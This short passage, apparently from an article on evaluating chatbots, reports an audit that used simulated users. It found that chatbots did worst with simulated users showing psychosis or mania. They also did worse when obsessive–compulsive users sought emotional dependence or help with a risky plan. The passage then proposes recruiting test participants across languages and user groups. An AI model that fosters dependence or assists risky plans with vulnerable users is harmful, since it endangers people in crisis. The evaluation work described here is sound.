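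In the audit, chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and best with those who had obsessive–compulsive disorder. But they did worse with obsessive–compulsive users who sought emotional dependence on the chatbot or help with a risky plan. A test that included only obsessive–compulsive users seeking reassurance would have missed this.

A written domain would also help developers decide which people to recruit for a comparison. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulation for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. A developer could recruit those people from every language and user group in its written domain and report each group's results separately.
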